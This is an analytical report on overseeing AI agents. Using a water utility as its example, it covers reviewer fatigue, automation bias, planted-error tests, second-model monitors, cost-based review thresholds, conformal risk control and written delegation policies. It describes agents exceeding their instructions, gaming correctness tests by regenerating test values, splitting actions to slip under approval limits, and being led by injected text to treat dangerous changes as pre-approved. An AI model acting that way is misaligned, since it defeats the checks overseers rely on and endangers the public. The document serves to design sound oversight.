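Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why industrial operators are often poorly prepared to supervise automation. Designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, then leave them the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. Operators have to monitor a process in which little happens, which people do badly, and take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires practice, but the automation now does the daily work that used to provide it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

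Later research distinguishes complacency, which means checking less because the machine is usually right, from automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Automation bias affects people who are looking carefully. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time. When it was deliberately wrong, they were right 46% of the time and inexperienced radiologists 20%, so expertise protected them only partly.

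Loss of skill is harder to show, because researchers have to observe the same kind of work before and after AI is introduced. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced a system that points out adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The patients were not randomly assigned, so a change in who received an unaided examination could explain part of the drop. The drop is still worrying, because the doctors were experienced and their exposure to the system was short.

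Adding a person can make the result worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was the better judge and to hurt when the AI was. The experiments predate today's agents and mostly measure average performance. At a water works, a reviewer who spoils some good decisions can still be worth having if they stop a decision that would poison people.

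### People reviewing agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution 4 or 5 out of 5.

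The participants who noticed a defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and paused more often without typing. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only seven people were advanced. Participants had far less trouble with visible failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* cites a real case in which a silent defect reached more than 170 applications, after an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked.

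*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested ordinary users on an easier task, in a simulation where an assistant proposed 18 actions over one day. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of these excess actions, along with about 6% of the actions they needed. Some of the excess actions were harmless, such as phoning the airport, which most of these people allowed. But 35% let the assistant read private messages, and 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

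The lowest hit rate comes from a coding study by Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers and, in each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They were working in a test environment and had little to lose, so developers with their own data at stake might be more careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to replace manual approval with an automatic reviewer, so independent replication would be useful.

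If the utility's operators catch 80% of dangerous chlorine targets, at most one in 520 of the agent's proposed targets can be dangerous, and the utility needs about 1,560 flawless trials to show this. If they catch only 14%, the limit tightens to about one in 2,250 and the number of trials rises to about 6,700. Evidence about how many dangerous targets the operators catch can therefore greatly reduce the testing the agent needs.

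### Whether overseeing wears down the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further than Bainbridge, arguing that overseeing agents damages the abilities it requires. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can follow, so people start to approve them by habit. Because the agent does the work, people also practise it less and become worse at judging it. If developers then train the next model on users' approvals, it may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would reduce scrutiny further.

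Mitchell and colleagues' position paper has no experiment of its own. It relies on research into older automation, studies of chatbots, developers' accounts of their own fatigue and some early laboratory findings, such as reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. One source close to the subject, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026), is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers. Passi is an author of both papers. Citing this research, Mitchell and colleagues report that developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Interviews can show that developers take such shortcuts, but not that the shortcuts get worse with use.

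Two other sources give better evidence of decline. Within a single session, Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Over months, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' code on GitHub. The reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

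However, the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code. People reasonably check a colleague's work less once they learn that the colleague is reliable. The reviewers who became more approving also commented less. The researchers interpreted this as a sign of habit, but it could also mean that the code was better and needed fewer comments.

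Some of the figures don't fit the argument that reviewers miss problems because they wear down. Anthropic's testers let through 83% of dangerous commands when they were fresh, so wear didn't cause most of the failures. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. If regular use of agents had blunted participants' judgement, frequent users should have done worse than the others, but they didn't. With 36 participants, however, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

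Mitchell and colleagues' claim that a person in the loop does not guarantee oversight is well supported. There is good evidence that overseeing wears people down over a shift, suggestive evidence that it does so over months, and little direct evidence that it causes a lasting loss of skill. They give no documented case of the training loop. They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines by arguing that a search engine returns documents for someone to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan. The distinction is fair, but the second-round improvement suggests that people can adapt if someone shows them what they missed.

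### Remedies and the evidence for them

Planted errors provide that feedback and measure the hit rate. The control centre inserts a proposal with a known fault among the real ones and records whether the operator stops it. Software blocks the proposal if the operator doesn't. Airports have long projected images of weapons onto their X-ray screens for the same purpose. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends such tests for any agent whose autonomy depends on human approval, and records of how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. If reviewers treat approval as a formality, an agent authorized only to propose actions is in practice acting on its own.

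Measuring an operator's hit rate precisely takes many planted errors. An operator who stops 40 of 50 has a true hit rate between about 66% and 90%. The planted errors also have to be as subtle as the agent's own mistakes, or the measured rate will be too high. Planting errors has some experimental support as a way to keep people alert. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped observers when the targets became rare again. With agents, the effect may fade quickly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* caught 12 of 24 silent defects immediately after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between.

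One remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers make their own judgment before seeing the agent's answer. At the utility, the duty operator would enter a chlorine target from the raw readings before the screen showed the agent's figure. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways to make people think first, with 199 participants. Together, the three methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Judging first also takes up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it suits a weekly chlorine target better than 400 proposals a shift.

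Explanations and tidier screens are more popular than other aids to review, but less effective. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, used to redesign the display of an agent that operates a web browser. With the final design, people found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. People who accepted a wrong answer often defended it by saying that the agent's procedure was reasonable. Reviewers should probably see the evidence before the agent's explanation of its work, if they see that explanation at all.

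A cap on volume gives reviewers more time for each decision. At 100 proposals a shift, they have nearly five minutes for each. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with every request. In this model, which is not a trial with people, a guard that forwards every request to the reviewer can protect less than one that forwards only a few. Without a cap, people may limit their own reviewing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 80 of its 290 reports partly to users who had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

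However, fewer requests do not guarantee better decisions. Another group in Yan's simulation set standing rules in advance, which reduced the requests from 18 to about 11 per person. The share of excess actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people asked to approve every action. Most of the group's rules required the system to ask, and when it did, people approved two-thirds of the excess actions. A cap on requests works only if the organisation removes the right ones and reviewers use the time they gain.

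The choice of agent also affects the review load, and a buyer who compares only accuracy can miss the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, or about 157 and 118 reviews for 400 proposals.

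Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of an agent's work, but did not test this. Rotation should help if approval rises because reviewers grow careless, but if they have instead learned which proposals to trust, it loses the benefit of that experience. It certainly hurts if it replaces an experienced operator with a novice.

Practice without the agent is the obvious way to counter loss of skill. Operators might set the chlorine target themselves one week in four, or handle simulated faults with the agent switched off. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend such practice, but they don't measure how much is needed to maintain a skill. The utility could find out by giving its operators the same simulated faults every six months and comparing the results.

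### A second model as reviewer

A language model can also review another model's actions. This is inexpensive, takes seconds and avoids the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers. Anthropic has made it the default for many users of Claude Code. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks risky actions before they run and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision.

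Anthropic tested the reviewing model on the dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. The model blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, about one in six of the earlier version's blocks would be justified, compared with one in 25 of the objections by the operator in the control centre.

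A reviewing model's hit rate depends on the cases, as a person's does, and other tests show worse results. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a trial on 128 ambiguous requests in software operations, in which auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of these were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without sending them to the reviewing model. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), five models supervised 87 agent runs, with the power to interrupt them. The best two, one of them a small open model, prevented considerable damage even after the researchers subtracted a penalty for interruptions. But the supervisors also raised false alarms on successful runs, 8% of the time with weaker agents and 18% with agents built on the model Qwen.

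In Anthropic's data, adding human review to a model's review would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The model let through 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only 6 of those (5%), although they refused 13.6% of all the commands. The commands the model missed seem to have been harder than average for people too. Control-room operators who know their plant might catch more than the hired testers did.

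Leaving the decision to a person can lose some of the benefit of the model's warnings. In a third group in Yan's simulation, a model flagged all seven excess actions for the user to decide on, and people approved 46% of them. The screen showed the action but not that the model considered it excessive, so a clearer warning might have helped. Where a wrong action would be dangerous, it is safer for the model's objection to block the action until someone finds a reason to allow it.

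A second reviewing model may miss the same errors as the first, since models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* that even different reviewers fail together if they work from the same incomplete information. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a data storage program. It achieved a sixfold speedup by regenerating the test's predictable values instead of storing them, and the program passed every correctness test. The written requirements did not say that the program must keep whatever users put in, so even a hundred reviewers checking the code against them could have approved it.

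Anthropic writes that its reviewing model does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Its tests also address a different problem from the utility's, because the model judges whether a user authorised an action. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's earlier messages as consent. A chlorine target can be authorised and still be wrong because a sensor is dirty. A second model that reads the same sensor will probably accept the agent's target. A technician with a hand-held test kit, or a simple formula that estimates chlorine from the dose and water flow, is much more likely to find the mistake.

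## Setting the threshold for unreviewed action

A technician with a test kit may find a bad chlorine target that two models missed, but the utility cannot send someone out to check every output. The rule's third premise is that the harm from an error in a critical function outweighs the time and money a review takes. An organisation can test this premise for each kind of action and record the result as a delegation threshold, the condition under which an agent's output may go unreviewed.

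### The cost rule

Whether review pays depends on the same four quantities as before: the chance of a harmful error *p*, the loss *L*, the reviewer's hit rate *d* and the cost of a review *c*. An unreviewed action has an expected loss of *pL*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so its expected cost is

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*.

Review is cheaper when this is less than *pL*, which gives the earlier condition, *pdL* > *c*.

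Suppose that a review costs $40 and catches 60% of harmful errors.

| Chance of error | Loss | Expected loss without review | Loss that review prevents | Loss that remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 | $500 | $10 | $6 | $4 | Skip review |
| 2 in 100 | $5,000 | $100 | $60 | $40 | Review |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $5,000 | $3,000 | $2,000 | Review, or don't delegate |

At an error rate of 2%, review is worth its cost once an error would cause a loss of about $3,300. False alarms raise that threshold. If the reviewer wrongly stops 2% of sound actions and each stoppage wastes $500, the average cost of a review rises to nearly $50.

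A $40 review is worthwhile for the $50 million action, but it still leaves an expected loss of $2,000 per action. If the agent takes 100 such actions a year, an accident gets past the reviewer about once in 250 years. Whether the utility should accept this depends on who would otherwise do the work. An engineer who charges $100 and makes a harmful error once in 50,000 times has an expected cost of $1,100, compared with $2,040 for the agent with review, so the engineer should keep doing the work. If the engineer errs as often as the agent does before review, the engineer's expected cost is $5,100, and the agent with review is the better choice.

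These comparisons sort actions into three zones:

- Unreviewed: a review would cost more than the loss it prevents.
- Reviewed: the review pays for itself, and the agent with review costs less than a person doing the work.
- Not delegated: so much loss gets past the reviewer that a person should do the work.

### Where the expected loss misleads

Of the four numbers in the cost rule, *p* is often the hardest to find. An organisation can calculate the break-even error rate, *c*/(*dL*), above which review pays, and test whether the agent's error rate is lower. For the $500 action the break-even rate is 13%, and 21 trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the agent's rate is lower. For the $50 million action it is one in 750,000, which would take about 2.25 million trials without a failure. Testing can justify skipping review when little is at stake, but an organisation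 that skips review when the largest losses are possible is probably guessing the error rate.

Very different risks can also have the same average loss. A 2% chance of losing $500 and a one-in-five-million chance of losing $50 million both have an expected loss of $10, so the cost rule would leave both actions unreviewed. The utility can pay for the $500 losses from its ordinary budget, and their yearly total is fairly predictable. A single $50 million loss could bankrupt it. If the $50 million represents the harm from poisoning a town, savings elsewhere don't make up for it.

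The size of the loss depends on whether anyone can undo the action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. An agent can reschedule a meeting it booked wrongly, but it cannot take back an email it sent to outsiders. Even a database change may be hard to reverse if it has triggered a contract or a sale.

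Undoing an action doesn't always undo its harm. The duty operator can restore the old chlorine target in seconds, but the water that has already left the works is on its way to customers. If treated water stays in a tank for four hours, the utility can still stop an overdose when a laboratory test takes two hours, but not when it takes a day. An organisation can make some actions reversible by delaying them, as Railway did when it began to hold every deletion for 48 hours. Reversible mistakes also provide evidence about *p* with little lasting harm, because the utility can count and correct them.

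Small losses may also do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that each badly timed pump start lowers a reservoir by two centimetres. One such start does no harm, but a hundred lower the water by two metres if the level doesn't recover between them, and that may leave a district without supply. A utility that estimates the loss from each start separately will conclude that none is worth reviewing.

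### A ceiling before the cost test

These problems are worst when the possible loss is large, so an organisation should limit the loss before it compares costs. The utility might decide that no unreviewed action may endanger anyone, interrupt the supply or cost more than $20,000. To check an action against this ceiling, it assumes that the agent is wrong and counts only the barriers that would still work. Any action that could exceed the ceiling goes to a reviewer, however low its estimated error rate. The utility then applies the cost rule to the remaining actions.

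The order matters because a small enough *p* makes the product *pdL* small, however large the loss. A manager who wants to skip review can usually find a reason to believe that the agent rarely errs, but it is harder to argue that a reservoir cannot run dry.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) applies the same principle to the decision whether to build an agent. A team assesses the proposed agent against six criteria, including bounded risk and a measurable advantage over the current process. Irreversible or high-stakes actions disqualify the agent no matter how many criteria it meets. The joint guidance on agents similarly puts resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until evaluation methods and standards mature, according to Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

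A ceiling ignores benefits, so it will sometimes keep work from an agent that would do it more safely than people. Evidence can reduce this problem. The utility can set a second, higher ceiling above which it doesn't delegate at all. Chlorine dosing would start above that ceiling, because the operator and the trip don't provide enough protection if the agent is always wrong. Once the agent has passed the 1,560 trials calculated earlier, it can begin to propose targets for review. An estimated error rate shouldn't be enough without those trials.

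### Deferring when the agent is unsure

The cost rule uses one error rate for a whole kind of action, although some outputs are much safer than others. Of the $5,000 actions, 2% are harmful. Reviewing all of them costs $80 per action, including the errors that get through, and reviewing none costs $100. If the agent marks 10% of its outputs as doubtful, and 15.5% of those are harmful compared with 0.5% of the rest, reviewing only the doubtful ones costs $57.50 per action.

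Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule of this kind for pattern-recognition systems. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates it, the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of abstaining. That cost is fixed, as if whoever took over the case never erred. With a reviewer who catches only a share *d* of errors, the utility should review an output when the agent's confidence is below

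1 − *c*/(*dL*).

For the $5,000 actions, the threshold is 98.7%. Chow's rule minimizes errors for a given share of abstentions if the system's probabilities are exactly right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when those probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data and reports better results on satellite and aerial images.

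Chow's rule also ignores differences between reviewers and between cases. An experienced operator may be much better than the agent after a flood and slightly worse on a routine day. Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues introduced in 2018, accounts for both. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), the loss that the system learns to minimise includes the expert's decisions, and the cost of consulting each expert can vary from case to case. The system then learns to hand over the cases that the expert is likely to handle better.

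The mathematical guarantee for learning to defer is called consistency. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) proves that one training method has it, meaning that the rule that minimises the training objective, out of all possible rules, is also the best possible division of work. This doesn't guarantee good results from a limited model and a few hundred records. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* points out that several earlier methods could miss a perfect rule even when the model could represent one. The utility would also need records of its operators' decisions on many similar cases, and would have to assume that they will keep deciding the same way. That is doubtful, because people's hit rates change with fatigue and with the share of bad cases they see.

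### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control makes no assumption that the agent's confidence is accurate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it to keep the expected loss of a model below a chosen limit. The utility could apply it in three steps:

1. Collect *n* past outputs that experts have checked, with the agent's confidence in each.
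2. For each possible confidence threshold, count the harmful outputs that would have gone unreviewed. Call this number *k*.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) is no more than the limit α.

With 1,000 past outputs and a limit of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful outputs. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next output, which nobody has checked yet. If the agent's confidence is no better than a random number, the method still meets the limit, but it has to send many sound outputs to review. If 2% of outputs were harmful in that case, a little over half of all outputs would need review.

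*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over both the past data and the next case. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of growths in the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each growth that the model missed. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual divisions must have exceeded 10%. Like a perfect test record, the average can also hide failures concentrated on flood days.

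The method has four other conditions, and critical operations strain each of them:

- The past and future cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new model or a drought breaks this condition, and *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) acknowledges that practical data may not satisfy it.
- The loss must have a known maximum. If the utility counts losses in dollars, with a maximum of $50 million and a limit of $10 per action, it needs about five million past outputs even if none of them was harmful.
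- More caution must never increase the loss. Sending more outputs to a reviewer can do so if the queue delays an urgent pump start. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to the maximum.
- The most cautious setting must itself meet the limit in every case. A reviewer who misses 40% of errors doesn't meet it, so the method can limit the harm from unreviewed outputs but not the harm that gets past the reviewer.

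*CARE* (2026) applies such methods to medical summaries, which are much like the utility's shift summaries. It uses conformal risk control to limit invented statements. To limit omissions, it has to adjust two settings at once, so it uses a different statistical procedure. Both methods assume that future documents come from the same distribution as past ones.

### How well agents predict their own success

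Recent evidence gives little support for using an agent's stated confidence to decide what goes unreviewed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. Another agent built on the same model then examined each solution and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Separation of successes from failures (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) |
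|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The results illustrate how Chow's rule can fail. When Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, only about a fifth of the solutions were correct. With a threshold of 98.7%, those solutions would have gone unreviewed. However, developers have since replaced all three models, and overconfidence shows up most on tasks as hard as the ones tested.

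An organisation can correct the average estimate by comparing past estimates with past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this almost eliminated the gap between predicted and actual success. But the correction shifts the estimates without changing their order, so it doesn't help tell good solutions from bad ones. After the correction, most solutions would have an estimate near 35%, and all of them would go to review.

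Asking the checking agent to look for bugs instead of confirming that the solution worked helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions it gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. Gemini and Claude also became slightly better at telling successful solutions from failed ones, though this could be due to chance. A second opinion from another company's model helped little. Before any work began, the three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

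Confidence estimates that don't rely on the agent's own statement look more promising. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) trained a simple model on signals from the agent's whole run and report better estimates than existing methods on eight benchmarks. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted success from the model's internal activity, which worked better than judging by its text. Their tests covered only fairly small models on database and programming tasks, and the method needs access to that internal activity, which suppliers of commercial models rarely give their customers.

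Training an agent to state its confidence accurately has a more limited effect. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), small models rewarded for accurate predictions learned which tasks they would fail, but mostly not which attempts at a given task would fail. A utility could use such predictions to decide which tasks to keep for its staff, but they would be much less useful for judging whether today's pump schedule is wrong.

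### Who decides when approval is needed

An agent that decides when to ask for approval effectively sets its own delegation threshold. An error can then lead the agent to skip the review that would have caught it, because an agent that mistakes a dirty sensor's reading for a real drop in chlorine will also treat its correction as routine. An attacker can exploit this by adding a hidden sentence to a supplier's document to describe a dangerous change as pre-approved maintenance.

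*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, therefore advises against relying on a language model that has been exposed to the same untrusted content as the request. The final decision should follow fixed rules, although a model's assessment may be one of the inputs they check. The rules can use the type of action, the equipment it affects, the time of day and the number of recent requests. At the utility, a short program could compare a proposed target with the last approved one and ignore the agent's description of the change.

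The organisation also can't rely on the agent's instructions to enforce the rules. IMDA recommends building approval controls into the system itself, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a requirement that appears only in its prompt. The system should block any kind of action that no policy covers.

Fixed rules are crude, and an agent may notice a danger that nobody foresaw. The utility can therefore let the agent add a review that the rules don't require, but never skip one that they do. An overconfident agent then does no more harm than it would under the rules alone, and an overly cautious one wastes some of the reviewers' time.

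Organisations can also approve a routine operation once and let it run again without further review. AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of values or piece of equipment, and making it easy to revoke. Provided that someone rechecks it when the pipework changes, an approval to flush one pipe for ten minutes on Sunday nights is much safer than one for "all valve commands", which would remove a whole class of actions from review.

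### Written delegation policies

Several organisations and researchers have turned these ideas into written policies. Arora and colleagues sort actions into three tiers, autonomous, advisory and prohibited, which correspond to the three zones. Their main example is an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* classifies the university's AI systems as low, moderate or high risk and lists actions that need a person's approval. Singapore's framework leaves the tiers to each organisation but describes how some companies have set them, including Dayos, a software company that uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests.

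| Policy | Unreviewed | Needs approval | Not delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital agent (Arora and colleagues) | Read the patient's chart; compare medication lists | Draft discharge instructions | Sign discharge orders; send instructions to the patient; change standing medication orders |
| Stanford | Search, retrieve and summarise low-risk data | External messages, spending, deletions, permission changes, updates to official records | No such category |
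| Dayos (IMDA) | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries (60% of tickets) | Corrections to accounts and data links (30%) | Live software releases, security changes, permission changes (10%) |

The hospital policy is the most detailed. It sets conditions under which the agent must stop, such as information missing from a chart for two hours, and requires the tier boundaries to be retested whenever the model changes. The hospital must also state in advance what results would justify using the agent, such as at least 20% fewer delays or medication errors over 90 patient episodes. But the policy overlooks omissions. Comparing medication lists is in the autonomous tier, so if the agent misses a dangerous combination, the instructions sent to the clinician for approval won't mention it. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners while developing the scheme but haven't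 yet tested it on real systems.

Stanford's tiers are quick to apply but harder to interpret. A system counts as low risk if it has any of several features, such as easily reversible actions, and as high risk if it has any of several others. A system can therefore qualify as both, in which case the higher tier presumably applies. The scheme grew out of data protection rules, so its high-risk examples, which include critical infrastructure management, count only if the system handles administrative, high-risk or health data. A pump controller may handle none of these and so fall outside the high-risk examples.

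Dayos scored each type of ticket by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. It treats the tickets that the agent handles automatically as fully reversible, and a reviewer checks a sample of them every two weeks. The reversibility rating is questionable for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access in a minute, but anyone who had it for an hour may have copied the files. Dayos also doesn't let the agent modify permissions, and it is unclear how granting access differs from modifying permissions. The framework reports that the agent saves $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate, so readers can't judge whether tickets are in the right tiers.

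### Splitting work into small pieces

A large action can get past any threshold for single actions if it is divided into small ones. An agent that may spend $500 without approval can spend $50,000 in a hundred purchases, and one that may adjust the chlorine target by 0.1 milligrams per litre can raise it from 0.8 to 1.8 in ten steps. This can happen without an attacker or a scheming employee, because agents routinely break their work into steps, and steps small enough to need no approval help them finish.

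The utility should limit the total as well as each single action. For chlorine, it can measure each change from the last target that an expert approved, so ten small steps count the same as one large one. It should also limit spending per month, records deleted per day, and pump starts per hour, since frequent starts damage the motors. If a daily allowance resets at midnight, the agent can use it twice within a few minutes, so each limit should cover a rolling period, such as the past 24 hours.

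To choose the limit, the utility can assume that a single mistake, such as misreading a bulletin, makes every unreviewed action in the period wrong. With a loss ceiling of $20,000 and a possible loss of $500 per action, it can allow 40 actions before a person has to review them. If errors were instead independent and occurred at a rate of 2%, the loss from 40 actions would average $400.

Cumulative limits can also change the result of the cost test. Reviewing a single $500 action saves $6 and costs $40, so it isn't worthwhile. Now suppose that one batch in 200 is entirely wrong because of a shared mistake, and that for $40 an expert can examine enough of a batch to catch 60% of such cases. The review then prevents an expected loss of

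0.005 × 0.6 × $20,000 = $60,

so it pays to review the batch even though it doesn't pay to review any one action in it.

In an example from Singapore's framework, the human resources director at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin before each monthly payroll run. Secure hardware outside the agent checks every action and blocks any that exceed the agent's authority. Small overpayments therefore can't add up to more than the margin. The cap wouldn't catch a payment of the right amount to the wrong person, so the account details need a separate check.

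A threshold based on totals works only for actions measured in the same unit, but some harmful combinations involve different kinds of actions. Reading a customer's file and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending an email after reading the file can leak its contents. Arora and colleagues forbid certain combinations of tools and require a person or a fixed program to check the result before a later step changes anything. A list of forbidden combinations covers only those that someone has thought of.

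The count also has to include every agent that can contribute to the same harm. If the company with forty plants let each site's agent postpone one overhaul of a standby pump, all forty overhauls could be postponed without any agent exceeding its limit. With a company-wide limit of two, the third postponement would go to an engineer, who could ask why so many plants were postponing the same job.

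## Actions that must happen faster than a person can review

Under the thresholds so far, a person reviews the most dangerous actions, but some of these actions must happen too quickly for review. When a falling tree short-circuits a high-voltage line, the grid's equipment has to disconnect the line in roughly a tenth of a second, because a longer delay can destroy a transformer or destabilise distant generators. A rule requiring expert review of every critical action would forbid this automatic disconnection.

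### Machines that already act alone

Power companies use protective relays to disconnect short-circuited lines faster than a person could. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line, compares them with fixed limits and signals a circuit breaker to open if the readings indicate a short circuit. The relay usually decides within one or two cycles of the alternating current, and the breaker needs a few more. Each cycle lasts about 17 or 20 milliseconds, depending on the grid's frequency.

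A nuclear reactor's protection system also acts without waiting for a person. In a common arrangement, four separate channels measure quantities such as pressure, and the system shuts the reactor down when any two channels show that a quantity has passed its limit. In most pressurised-water reactors, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. The system cuts the current, and the rods fall into the core within a few seconds, as they would in a power failure.

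Engineers review these actions in advance because nobody can review them as they happen. A relay, for example, can only open a breaker, so engineers can calculate its settings, test it with simulated faults and predict what it will do. Advance review works for a device with very few possible actions, but not for an agent.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an equally narrow aircraft system. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor was still shouting over the radio when the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), the system contains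 no machine learning. It has one manoeuvre and intervenes only after a pilot would have acted.

Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation where people are physically too slow, such as balancing loads on a grid within milliseconds, but only if the system's design and safeguards ensure safety. Language-model agents usually take seconds to answer, so they could not do the job of a protective relay. The need for speed is therefore a good argument for fixed protective devices, but it supports using agents only for actions that can wait a few seconds and can't wait for a person.

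### A simple controller that guards a complicated one

Engineers can let an unproven controller take these actions without review by using the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items, prevent it from adding, deleting or altering any, and check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The output is therefore always correct, even if the fast program is badly flawed.

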